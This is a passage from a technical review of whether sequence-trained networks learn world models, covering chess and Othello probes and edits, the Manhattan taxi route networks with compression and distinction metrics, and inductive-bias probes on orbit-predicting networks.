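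Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones in Othello-GPT's activations after layer 5 of 8, so information about legality is present well before the output. They did not test whether the network uses that information, leaving that to future work.

The weakness of the Board State Oracle is harder to dismiss, because it comes from the network's behaviour in actual games. If the last-layer probe accurately shows the board that the network used earlier, then making that board wrong should cause errors. But the oracle looks for positions where the probe is wrong, and the network may have computed the board correctly in many of them. Balogh and Jelasity's probes used the labels "black" and "white", which are harder for a linear probe to read than "mine" and "yours". In the next-token Lichess network, they were right about only 92% of the squares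 where there was a piece or the probe reported one.

The types of illegal move don't settle the question either. Balogh and Jelasity note that only two types clearly indicate a mistaken board: trying to move a piece from an empty square and trying to move an opponent's piece. The most common errors included choosing a piece that couldn't legally move and making moves such as jumping over another piece. Either a wrong board or misapplied rules could cause these errors.

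Both sets of results can be true of the same network. It might use its board in most positions and still be unsound, because the board is sometimes wrong or because some moves come from heuristics that don't use the board. Davis and colleagues found that most of their network's rare illegal predictions came just after a pawn promotion, which takes up only about one token in a thousand. Edits to black queens on White's first rank, where Black's pawns promote, were also among the least successful. The network apparently handles the board less well in situations that were rare in its training data.

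### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers found evidence that a chess model uses the board that can be read from it by editing the middle layers in ordinary games. The evidence against this comes from reading the last layer in games that an opponent has made difficult. Balogh and Jelasity have published their networks, so other researchers could edit those networks' middle layers when the networks make mistakes.

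Researchers would train probes with "mine" and "yours" labels on every layer, using both human and random games, and confirm on ordinary positions that edits based on the probes work. They would then let the Illegal Move Oracle play until the network predicts an illegal move, such as moving a rook through a square where the true position has a pawn. Finally, they would read the board from the middle layers and compare it with the true position.

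If the middle layers show that square as empty, the researchers would edit their activations to add the pawn. As controls, they would add a random vector of the same length and, separately, change a square irrelevant to the rook's move. If only the correct edit makes the rook's move improbable and a legal move the most likely, the network was using its board and the error arose when it computed the board. If the edit has no effect, although similar edits work in ordinary positions, the network probably wasn't using the board in that position.

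If the middle layers instead show the pawn correctly, the researchers could delete another piece and see whether the predicted moves change as the rules require. If they do, the network is using its board but misapplying the rules for the rook. Otherwise, Balogh and Jelasity are probably right about the positions in which their networks fail.

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits must become weaker as the game gets longer for the network to keep producing valid moves. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, warn that directions taken from a trained probe may not match the ones a model uses for its predictions. Before treating a failed edit after 60 random moves as evidence that the model doesn't use the board, researchers would therefore need to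 show that the same edit, at a strength suited to that length, works after 60 moves of human play.

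## Does a model treat the same situation the same way? The Manhattan taxi experiments

If a network tracks the position in a game, it should allow the same continuations after any two lists of moves that reach the same position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into a test that uses a network's predictions, not its activations. They applied it to Othello networks and to networks trained on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Several networks did almost perfectly on the legal-move test but very badly on the new one. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside one of the taxi networks and argued that its map of Manhattan was accurate after all.

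### How a model that knows nothing can pass the legal-move test

Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to explain the problem. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so the state is the number of discs in each column. Suppose a model gives every column a probability of 1/7 on every turn. If the grid has 1,000 rows, this model predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, although it has no information about the board.

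The legal-move test checks only the next move, and different states often allow the same next moves. Suppose column 3 has room for one more disc on one board and for two more on another. Dropping one disc there is legal on both boards, but dropping two is legal only on the second. Vafa and colleagues give a pair of boards for which the shortest sequence legal on only one board has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

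Vafa and colleagues base their metrics on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the late 1950s about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules. According to the theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. If two histories lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them, though it may be long.

*Sequence compression* measures whether a network treats two histories the same way when they lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after the first history. The pair passes if the network gives every move in those continuations a probability above 1% when they follow the second history. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

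*Sequence distinction* uses two histories that lead to different states. Let *D* be the set of continuations that are legal after the first history and illegal after the second, and let *D̂* be the set that the network accepts after the first and rejects after the second. *B* and *B̂* contain only the shortest members of each set, which end at the move that separates the two histories. The metric has two parts:

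recall = |*B* ∩ *D̂*| / |*B*|

precision = |*B̂* ∩ *D*| / |*B̂*|

Recall is the share of the real differences that the network detects, and precision is the share of the differences it detects that are real. The model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 accepts every continuation after every history, so it detects no differences and its recall is 0. Its compression would be perfect for the same reason, so a compression score means little without the distinction scores.

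### Directions through Manhattan

The street map that Vafa and colleagues used has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each linking one intersection to the next. A training sequence gives a start and a destination, lists each move as one of eight compass directions, and ends with a stop token. It doesn't include the intersections along the way, so to be sure which moves are legal after "north, north, east", a network has to work out where those moves lead from the start. The state is the current intersection together with the destination.

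They made three sets of routes and trained a transformer on each.

| Training routes | How the researchers made them | Number of routes | Parameters in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | The shortest route between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides | 2.9 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest | The same, after random traffic delays lengthened the streets | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
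| Random | Random legal moves from a random start | 91 million | 1.5 billion |

All three networks seemed to have learned the city's street map. Given pairs of start and destination that were not in their training data, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the shortest-path network found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. However, they did much worse on the new metrics.

| Training routes | Legal top predictions | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
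|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two networks trained on efficient routes failed on both metrics. The network trained on random walks distinguished different states but often treated the same state inconsistently.

Its score of 0.50 is better than it looks because the test is very strict. If each of the 30 continuations has about 60 moves, the network's predictions for a pair must agree on 1,800 moves in a row. Random disagreement on one move in 2,600 would make half of all pairs fail. The same network scored 100% when each continuation was a single move. The cut-off also matters. In a smaller run with a cut-off of 0.01% instead of 1%, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on recall. The other two networks did badly on distinction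 at every cut-off.

### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each network's routes. They sampled routes between 6,400 random pairs of starting points and destinations and fed them to an algorithm that uses real streets wherever it can. When a route contains an illegal move, the algorithm adds a false street in that direction, leading to the nearby intersection that allows the largest number of the moves that follow. The random-walk network's map contained many false streets, including some labelled northwest that ran east and others that passed over other streets.

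A network with a perfect map that made occasional random slips would also produce false streets. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and randomly changed a direction in about 20% of them, the same share as the network had got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are not isolated random slips. But the algorithm turns every illegal move into a street, whatever its cause, so we can't tell from the drawing whether the network has the wrong map or has the right map but loses track of where the taxi is on it. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) quotes Vafa taking the stronger view that the model "just didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

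As a practical test, the researchers forced the network to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced its move with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination within the length limit. Random detours used any legal move, and adversarial detours used the legal move the network ranked lowest. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Probability of a detour at each step | Shortest-path network, adversarial | Random-walk network, random | Random-walk network, adversarial |
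|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The experiment changed individual moves and closed no streets. Such a drop happened only in the networks trained on shortest or noisy shortest routes. A shortest route never includes a detour, so a single forced move gives the shortest-path network an input unlike anything in its training data. The random-walk network was trained on aimless routes, and it performed well until most of its moves were forced.

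### Random and championship games of Othello

The kind of training data made the same difference in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' random-game and championship networks.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

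By these measures, the random-game network has very nearly recovered the rules of Othello. The probes and edits supported the same conclusion, but this evidence is independent of them because it doesn't involve the network's activations. In the MIT article, Vafa attributes the result to random games containing the full range of possible moves, including bad ones that a champion would never play.

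The championship network's compression score of 0.00 probably exaggerates its failure. A network that imitates strong players gives many legal moves a probability near the 1% cut-off, so small differences in probability can make a pair fail. The detour test is better evidence because it only requires legal moves. All of this network's games were valid without detours, but only 5% were valid with 10% random detours. Li and colleagues had found that the network's top prediction was illegal in 5.17% of test positions, and at that rate about 96% of 60-move games would contain an illegal move. The network therefore seems to have scored perfectly without detours because those games stayed close to familiar play.

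### What Beckmann and colleagues found in the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues studied the taxi network trained on random routes. It has 48 layers, and its activations are vectors of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. The result is a direction in the activations, called a *feature*, that stands for that intersection. To read the taxi's location, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

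To check that the network uses this location, they edited it, in what they call a teleportation test. Suppose the destination is one move east of intersection X and one move north of intersection T. The taxi arrives at X, so the network should predict "east". The researchers then change the activations *h* at layer 11:

*h*′ = *h* + 1.5 *u*_T − 1.5 *u*_X

Here *u*_T and *u*_X are the features for the two intersections. If the network uses the location that the features encode, it should now predict "north", although the written record still leads to X. It switched correctly in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when the edit used the features of random intersections and 0% without the edit.

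A map shows both intersections and the streets that connect them. Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network had learned these connections in two ways. In the steering test, they added the feature for one intersection, gave the network a legal move and checked which intersection's feature grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. In the probing test, they trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection's feature from the activations. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

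The lower figure, from the steering test, is the better evidence. The features also encode latitude and longitude almost perfectly, so a probe could learn the rule "one block further north" and find the right neighbour even if the network hadn't computed it. The steering test has no trained component that could learn such a rule. Failing the steering test is harder to interpret, though, because when Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network, its steering scores fell later in training while its navigation improved.

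The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a pair of directions in its activations that together encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled that way, with a median error of 18.1° over 12 moves. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached its destination on only 23% of trips of 18 to 32 moves, down from 94%. The network therefore uses separate mechanisms to find legal moves and to choose among them.

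### How overlapping features lead to an illegal move

The network makes illegal moves despite having such a good map, and Beckmann and colleagues trace them to the way it stores the map. The 4,516 intersection features they measured lie mostly within 244 dimensions, far too few to give each one a direction at right angles to all the others. This is *superposition*, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as representing more features than there are dimensions. It causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up part of any feature that overlaps with it.

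Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write this as a sum. If each feature *u* has length 1 and is present with strength *a*, the score for feature *j* is

*u*ⱼ · *h* = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (*u*ⱼ · *u*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the feature's own strength and the rest is interference. In small networks and image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found that altered inputs can exploit this interference to cause misclassifications. In the taxi network, no attacker is needed. An illegal move can come about as follows.

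1. The taxi has made many moves but is still far from its destination. The signal for its true intersection weakens, perhaps from a strength of 450 to 240.
2. A wrong intersection whose feature overlaps with the true one by 0.4 also gets a score. At full strength it gets 0.4 × 450 = 180, which is 270 below the true intersection. With the weaker signal it gets 96, only 144 below.
3. Other activity in the same dimensions adds noise, typically about 55 in either direction. Noise will almost never close a gap of 270. It will occasionally close one of 144, since many intersections overlap with the true one and a route has many moves.
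4. The wrong intersection now has the highest score, and later layers raise the probability of the moves that are legal there.
5. If the network picks one of those moves and the taxi's real intersection has no street in that direction, the move is illegal.

The strengths in this example are round numbers close to those Beckmann and colleagues measured. The researchers also reproduced the failure by weakening the signal and adding noise in cases where the network had the right location, and the network began to make illegal moves.

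Most such slips are harmless because the network gives similar features to intersections with the same legal moves. If two intersections both allow only north and east, for example, confusing them can't immediately cause an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues call this grouping of features *affordance packing*, where an affordance is an action that a situation allows. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of the features were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. The network also works out the taxi's location partly from its own representations of recent locations, so it can often recover within a few moves.

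The table shows how the harm grows as the signal weakens. All figures are medians.

| Type of slip | Strength of the true signal | Overlap of the wrong feature with the true one | Share of legal moves in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then corrected | 360 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Illegal move from a similar feature | 244 | 0.38 | 33% |
| Illegal move after the signal breaks down | 171 | 0.08 | 0% |

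Vafa and colleagues' tests produce weak signals much more often than ordinary routes do. The pairs used to reconstruct the map were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go in 0.1% of moments on ordinary routes and 5.4% on the test routes, and 57% of the illegal moves happened at such moments. Repeated detours have a similar effect because they take the taxi away from its destination, much as Balogh and Jelasity's opponents drove chess networks into strange positions.

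Beckmann and colleagues also explain the compression score this way. They examined 146 pairs of histories that led to the same state. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations showed the correct intersection at the end of both histories. The failures arose later, in the continuations. When they kept the histories fixed and changed only the destination, compression fell from 0.98 for destinations up to 4 moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. This fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that the network scored 100% when the continuations had one move.

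### How much of the failure this explains

Beckmann and colleagues gave the network the taxi's correct location by adding the true intersection's feature at layer 11 after every move. This should fix the problem if losing the location is the only cause.

| Test | Without the edit | With the edit | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
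| Detour routes that succeed | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The edit prevented most of the illegal moves on ordinary test routes, which is good evidence for their account. But nearly a third of the compression pairs and more than a quarter of the detour routes still failed. The edit may be too crude, since it restores the signal at only one layer and leaves the noise in place. Clearing the noise too might prevent many more of these failures. Some failures may also have nothing to do with location. For example, on about a tenth of the detour routes, the network made no illegal move but stopped in the wrong place.

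Superposition explains less than the headline claim suggests. In the largest group of illegal moves, the strongest wrong feature hardly overlapped with the true one. This group made up 29% of all illegal moves, and 49% on the detour test. The weak signal and the noise seem to be the main causes of these failures, and Beckmann and colleagues accept that they involve more than interference between overlapping features.

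The random-walk network may also have had too little training. Vafa and colleagues trained it on one pass through its data, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) found that performance was still improving after that. A smaller network from that paper, which went through the same routes six times, succeeded on 77.5% of detour routes in Beckmann and colleagues' tests. Its compression score, 0.523, was no better than the larger network's, so the score doesn't always reflect a gain in reliability. The score can also be high for a useless network. Early in its training, another network scored 0.404 in Beckmann and colleagues' tests, when only 1.8% of its routes stayed on real streets.

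### Two figures for the shortest-path network

The reply's defense applies only to networks trained on random routes. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the shortest-path network and found little that resembles a map. Only 12.7% of intersections passed the 90% test, compared with 99.6% for the random-walk network, and the probing test found the correct next intersection for 23.5% of queries. Yet the goal compass was nearly as good as the random-walk network's, with a median error of 25.8°. A sense of direction and some knowledge of common routes may be enough to find shortest paths, but they help little after a detour.

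Vafa and colleagues' linear probe read the current intersection correctly 91% of the time from the same network, but that figure and the 12.7% measure different things. The 91% is the share of moments during routes when the probe was right, while the 12.7% is the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read correctly on at least 90% of visits. A method that is right on 80% of visits to every intersection would score 80% by the first measure and 0% by the second.

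The two teams also read the location differently. Vafa and colleagues trained a probe to find the combination of activations that best separates the intersections, whereas Beckmann and colleagues compared the activations with simple averages. When Beckmann and colleagues used both methods on the shortest-path network, the probe was right 92.3% of the time, close to Vafa and colleagues' 91%, and the averages were right 53.9% of the time.

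The network's activations therefore contain the taxi's location on most shortest routes, so the 12.7% is not the share of Manhattan that the network can recognise. But there is much less evidence that the network uses this location. In the teleportation test on this network, the probe's directions worked in 20.5% of cases and the averages in 35.5%, far below the success rates for the random-walk networks.

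### What remains in dispute

Both groups' results show that a network can score nearly perfectly on legal moves and still have a very poor map, and that training on varied routes produces a much better one. They also show that even the random-walk network becomes unreliable when most of its moves are forced. By Vafa and colleagues' definition, a network recovers the map only if it accepts every legal route and no illegal one, so this network fails whatever the cause. But if a world model is a state representation that follows the rules and affects the output, the network has one of Manhattan that works well on familiar routes and sometimes breaks down on long, strange ones, so Vafa's remark that it has no conception of the city is too strong.

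It is still unclear whether any of the model's false streets are really part of its internal map. A mistake in the map should appear repeatedly at the same intersection, even on short, ordinary trips. A mistake about the taxi's location should vary from trip to trip, and the illegal move should usually be legal at some other intersection with a high score. Beckmann and colleagues have some evidence of the second pattern. In one group of failures, the illegal move was legal at the strongest wrong intersection in 55% of cases, compared with 32% for a random intersection. Comparing each false street in the reconstructed map with the errors in the steering test would show how many belong to each kind.

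Researchers could also test this by training the network further on routes to distant destinations in only one part of the city, then trying detours in the rest. If the network already has a correct map of the whole city and only loses track of the taxi's location, it should improve in both parts. If it improves only where it has seen more routes, its map of the other streets was probably incomplete.

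## Does what a model has learned carry over to new tasks? Planetary orbits and Othello

The taxi experiments tested networks on the task they were trained on. Three of the researchers then asked whether a network that has learned one task uses the underlying state when it learns another. Their example came from astronomy. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers cannonballs and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that predicted orbits very accurately but did badly when they tried to teach it to predict forces from a few examples. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that much of the trouble came from the form of the data given to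 the network.

### The inductive bias probe

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on a new task, usually with much less data. Many rules can fit the same few examples, and a learner's *inductive bias* is the kind of rule it tends to learn. Suppose a learner sees the label 1 attached to the chess record e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6. If it bases its labels on the position, it should also give the label 1 to g1f3 b8c6 e2e4 e7e5, which leads to the same position. A learner that looks only at the last move may label the two records differently, because they end in different moves.

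Vafa and colleagues turned this into a test they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it doesn't read activations.

1. The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 inputs, each with the label of its state.
3. They record the copy's predictions on other inputs.
4. They repeat this with new random labels, 100 times in all.

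They then compare predictions in pairs. Let φ(*x*) be the state that input *x* leads to, and let *m*_D(*x*) be the prediction for *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. The two measures are

R-IB = *P*(*m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

D-IB = 1 − *P*(*m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same prediction for inputs that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different predictions for inputs that lead to different states.

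For example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can step right (R) or stay (S). The inputs R and RS both lead to position 2, while RR and RRS lead to position 3. The table shows invented predictions after four rounds of fine-tuning.

| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | R | RS | RR | RRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
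| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two pairs of inputs share a state, which gives eight comparisons over the four rounds. The predictions agree in six, so R-IB is 0.75. Four pairs have different states, which gives 16 comparisons. The predictions differ in four, so D-IB is 0.25. A perfect learner would get an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5. Its D-IB would be only 0.5 because two inputs with different states receive the same random label half the time.

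Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which would make both scores in the example 0.5. As with compression and distinction in the taxi tests, neither score means much alone, because a network that answered at random would get close to 0 for respecting states and 1 for distinguishing them.

### Accurate orbits and poor forces

The orbit network has 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Each record lists positions either a week or six months apart. The researchers cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and gave each bin its own token.

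The network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Even when it predicted 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. Because the outputs were now continuous numbers, they compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that is given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

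They also tried to teach it gravity directly. Newton's law gives the size of the force between a planet and its star as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets, with the true force given at 1% of the points. Its force vectors at the other points were poor. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true states did well.

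They then fine-tuned the network on thousands of other systems to predict the size of the force. On five samples of its predictions, they ran a symbolic regression, a search for the short formula that best fits a set of numbers. The search returned a different formula each time, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out the distance *r*, and sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). For the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law in all five samples.

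Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same pool of test systems. The search returns a short formula even when none fits, and a different set of points can easily produce a different formula. The formulas are therefore weak evidence that the network holds several laws of its own, though they are good evidence that its predictions don't follow Newton's law.

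The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle receives the masses. A planet much lighter than its star follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so the network could hardly infer that mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The test with force vectors is fairer, because they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit had length 1, and the right answer therefore depends only on where the planet is relative to the Sun. The network failed that test too, and it did poorly on the general probe when they trained it on pairs of bodies with comparable masses.

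In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three 2025 chatbots (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five solar systems and ten force values for each system, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the chatbots' predictions for the remaining points were poor. The experiment used only five systems and one style of prompt, so it doesn't show much about those models, let alone their successors.

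### Lattices and Othello

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares the simplest test to listening to a frog on a row of lily pads call out "left", "right" or "stay", and working out where it is. The researchers call the row a lattice. They trained five kinds of network on such calls, and five more networks on Othello games. The designs included transformers, two older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two newer ones (Mamba and Mamba-2). The last four process a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward.

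With two or three lily pads, the networks had a strong inductive bias towards the frog's position. The bias weakened as the row got longer, and the transformer consistently did worst. The "untrained" networks in the table started from random weights and were trained only on the small labelled datasets.

| Network | Five-pad lattice: respects states | Five-pad lattice: distinguishes states | Othello: respects states | Othello: distinguishes states |
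|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| RNN, untrained | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| RNN, trained | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the trained networks produced only legal moves on the lattice, and in Othello their top predictions were legal at least 99.2% of the time. But training on Othello made the transformer no better at respecting boards and worse at distinguishing them. This is surprising because Garg's linear probe identified about 99% of squares correctly from the original Othello-GPT.

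The random labels may explain part of the gap. The Othello inputs came from 210 legal orderings of the same ten moves, so that a network couldn't succeed just by noticing which squares were occupied. Many of the resulting boards probably differ by only a few discs. If a network represents each square separately, two such boards produce similar activations, and after 100 examples it will tend to give them the same label. That tendency helps with most real questions about a board, but it lowers the score here because a board's label has nothing to do with the labels of similar boards. A network could therefore score low at distinguishing boards even if it represents the board well.

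### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues propose another explanation, that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. In one test, they fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board. It often got the colour of some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. They say the network recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

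To measure this, they split pairs of different boards by whether the two boards had the same legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. The gap appeared in all five kinds of network, and also on the lattice, where the three middle pads all allow the same calls. The taxi network groups intersections in a similar way, which makes most of its confusions between them harmless.

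Boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common, which could produce some of the gap. Comparing pairs of boards that differ on the same number of squares would show how much of the gap comes from the moves themselves.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) offers independent evidence. Linear probes were more accurate on the squares that affect the legal next moves in a given position than on those that don't, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

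Rofin and colleagues also explain why a network learns squares that don't affect which moves are currently legal. Training directly adjusts the weights to improve the next prediction, and representing a disc on one of these squares doesn't help with that. But training also has two indirect influences. The activations at this move feed into predictions later in the game, when the disc may matter. The network also uses the same weights at every move, so a mechanism it needs for a square at move 30 will also run at move 12. Rofin and colleagues estimated how much each influence contributed during training. For squares that didn't affect the next move, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero, while the two indirect ones were positive. The network therefore represents the whole board, but less reliably for squares that don't affect the next move.

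### Transfer to ordinary questions about the board

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks on three new tasks, each an ordinary question about the board. Earlier training on Othello helped a great deal.

| Question about the board | Transformer starting from random weights | Transformer trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black discs or white ones? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
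| Does Black have more discs on the edge squares? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

On the first question, training on legal moves removed more than four fifths of the errors, so what the network learned clearly carried over to a task that depends on the colours of all the discs. Vafa and colleagues' broader statement that these networks "don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks" fits the results with random labels much better than the results on these questions.

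They also report that networks with better probe scores transferred better. They combine the two scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and give this ratio's correlation with performance on the three questions as 0.46 to 0.97, without a sign. The published scores reproduce these figures, but networks with higher ratios made larger errors, the opposite of what they report. Most of this correlation comes from the untrained RNN. Its predictions were so inconsistent that its score for distinguishing boards was 0.99, which gave it a ratio of about 23, compared with 1.4 to 4.5 for the other networks. Among the trained networks, the RNN also had the highest ratio and the worst results on all three questions. The probe may still measure something important, but these results don't show that it predicts how well a network will learn a useful task.

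### Unrelated tokens and the spatial map

Liu and colleagues trace the orbit network's failure partly to its 7,000 tokens. Each bin's token starts as a random vector, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 10. If it doesn't learn accurately where the bins lie, it can't compute the distance *r*, and so can't compute a force that depends on *r*².

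Liu and colleagues took the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and searched for the direction in its token vectors that best matched the true coordinate. The fit had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect. On an axis 100 AU long, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Because the network predicts orbits so precisely, it presumably recovers finer positions in some nonlinear way. Liu and colleagues accept that a nonlinear map is possible.

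In small experiments with sine waves, a network with twice as many tokens needed slightly more than twice as much data to learn an equally good map. Using fewer tokens was the most effective remedy, but it makes the bins coarser and the predictions less precise.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers, so that it has the map from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. When the network generates an orbit, it feeds each prediction back in as input, and small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target, which taught the network to recover from errors. With a suitable amount of noise, plain numbers worked better than tokens at every training set size they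 tried.

### Why the context length matters

The new network still didn't reliably learn Newton's account. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force on the planet and for the measurements that define its elliptical orbit, such as length, width and orientation. They varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use.

| Context length | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
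|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With two positions, the network can estimate the planet's velocity and continue in a straight line. To get the next position right, it then has to add the effect of gravity:

*r*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*r*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁ + Δ*t*² *a*(*r*ₜ), where *a*(*r*) = −*GM* *r* / |*r*|³

Here *r* is the planet's position relative to the star, *M* is the star's mass, Δ*t* is the time between positions and *a* is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. Liu and colleagues set *GM* to 1 and Δ*t* to 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). In a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts that point by 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network that can use only two positions has to compute something equivalent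 to this shift.

With 100 positions, which cover at least one full orbit, a network can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. This method is also less sensitive to noise. If each coordinate has a random error of 0.1, the straight-line step is typically off by about 0.22, more than five times the shift due to gravity. Fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out most of these errors. Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately.

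Their repair also depends on a simpler setting than the original. They used a single planet and kept the star's mass constant, so the force depends only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues used stars ranging from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the Sun. A planet can have the same position and velocity around a light star or a heavy one, so two positions aren't enough to work out the star's mass. A network would need at least a third position to determine how sharply the path bends, so a context of two would be too short for the original problem.

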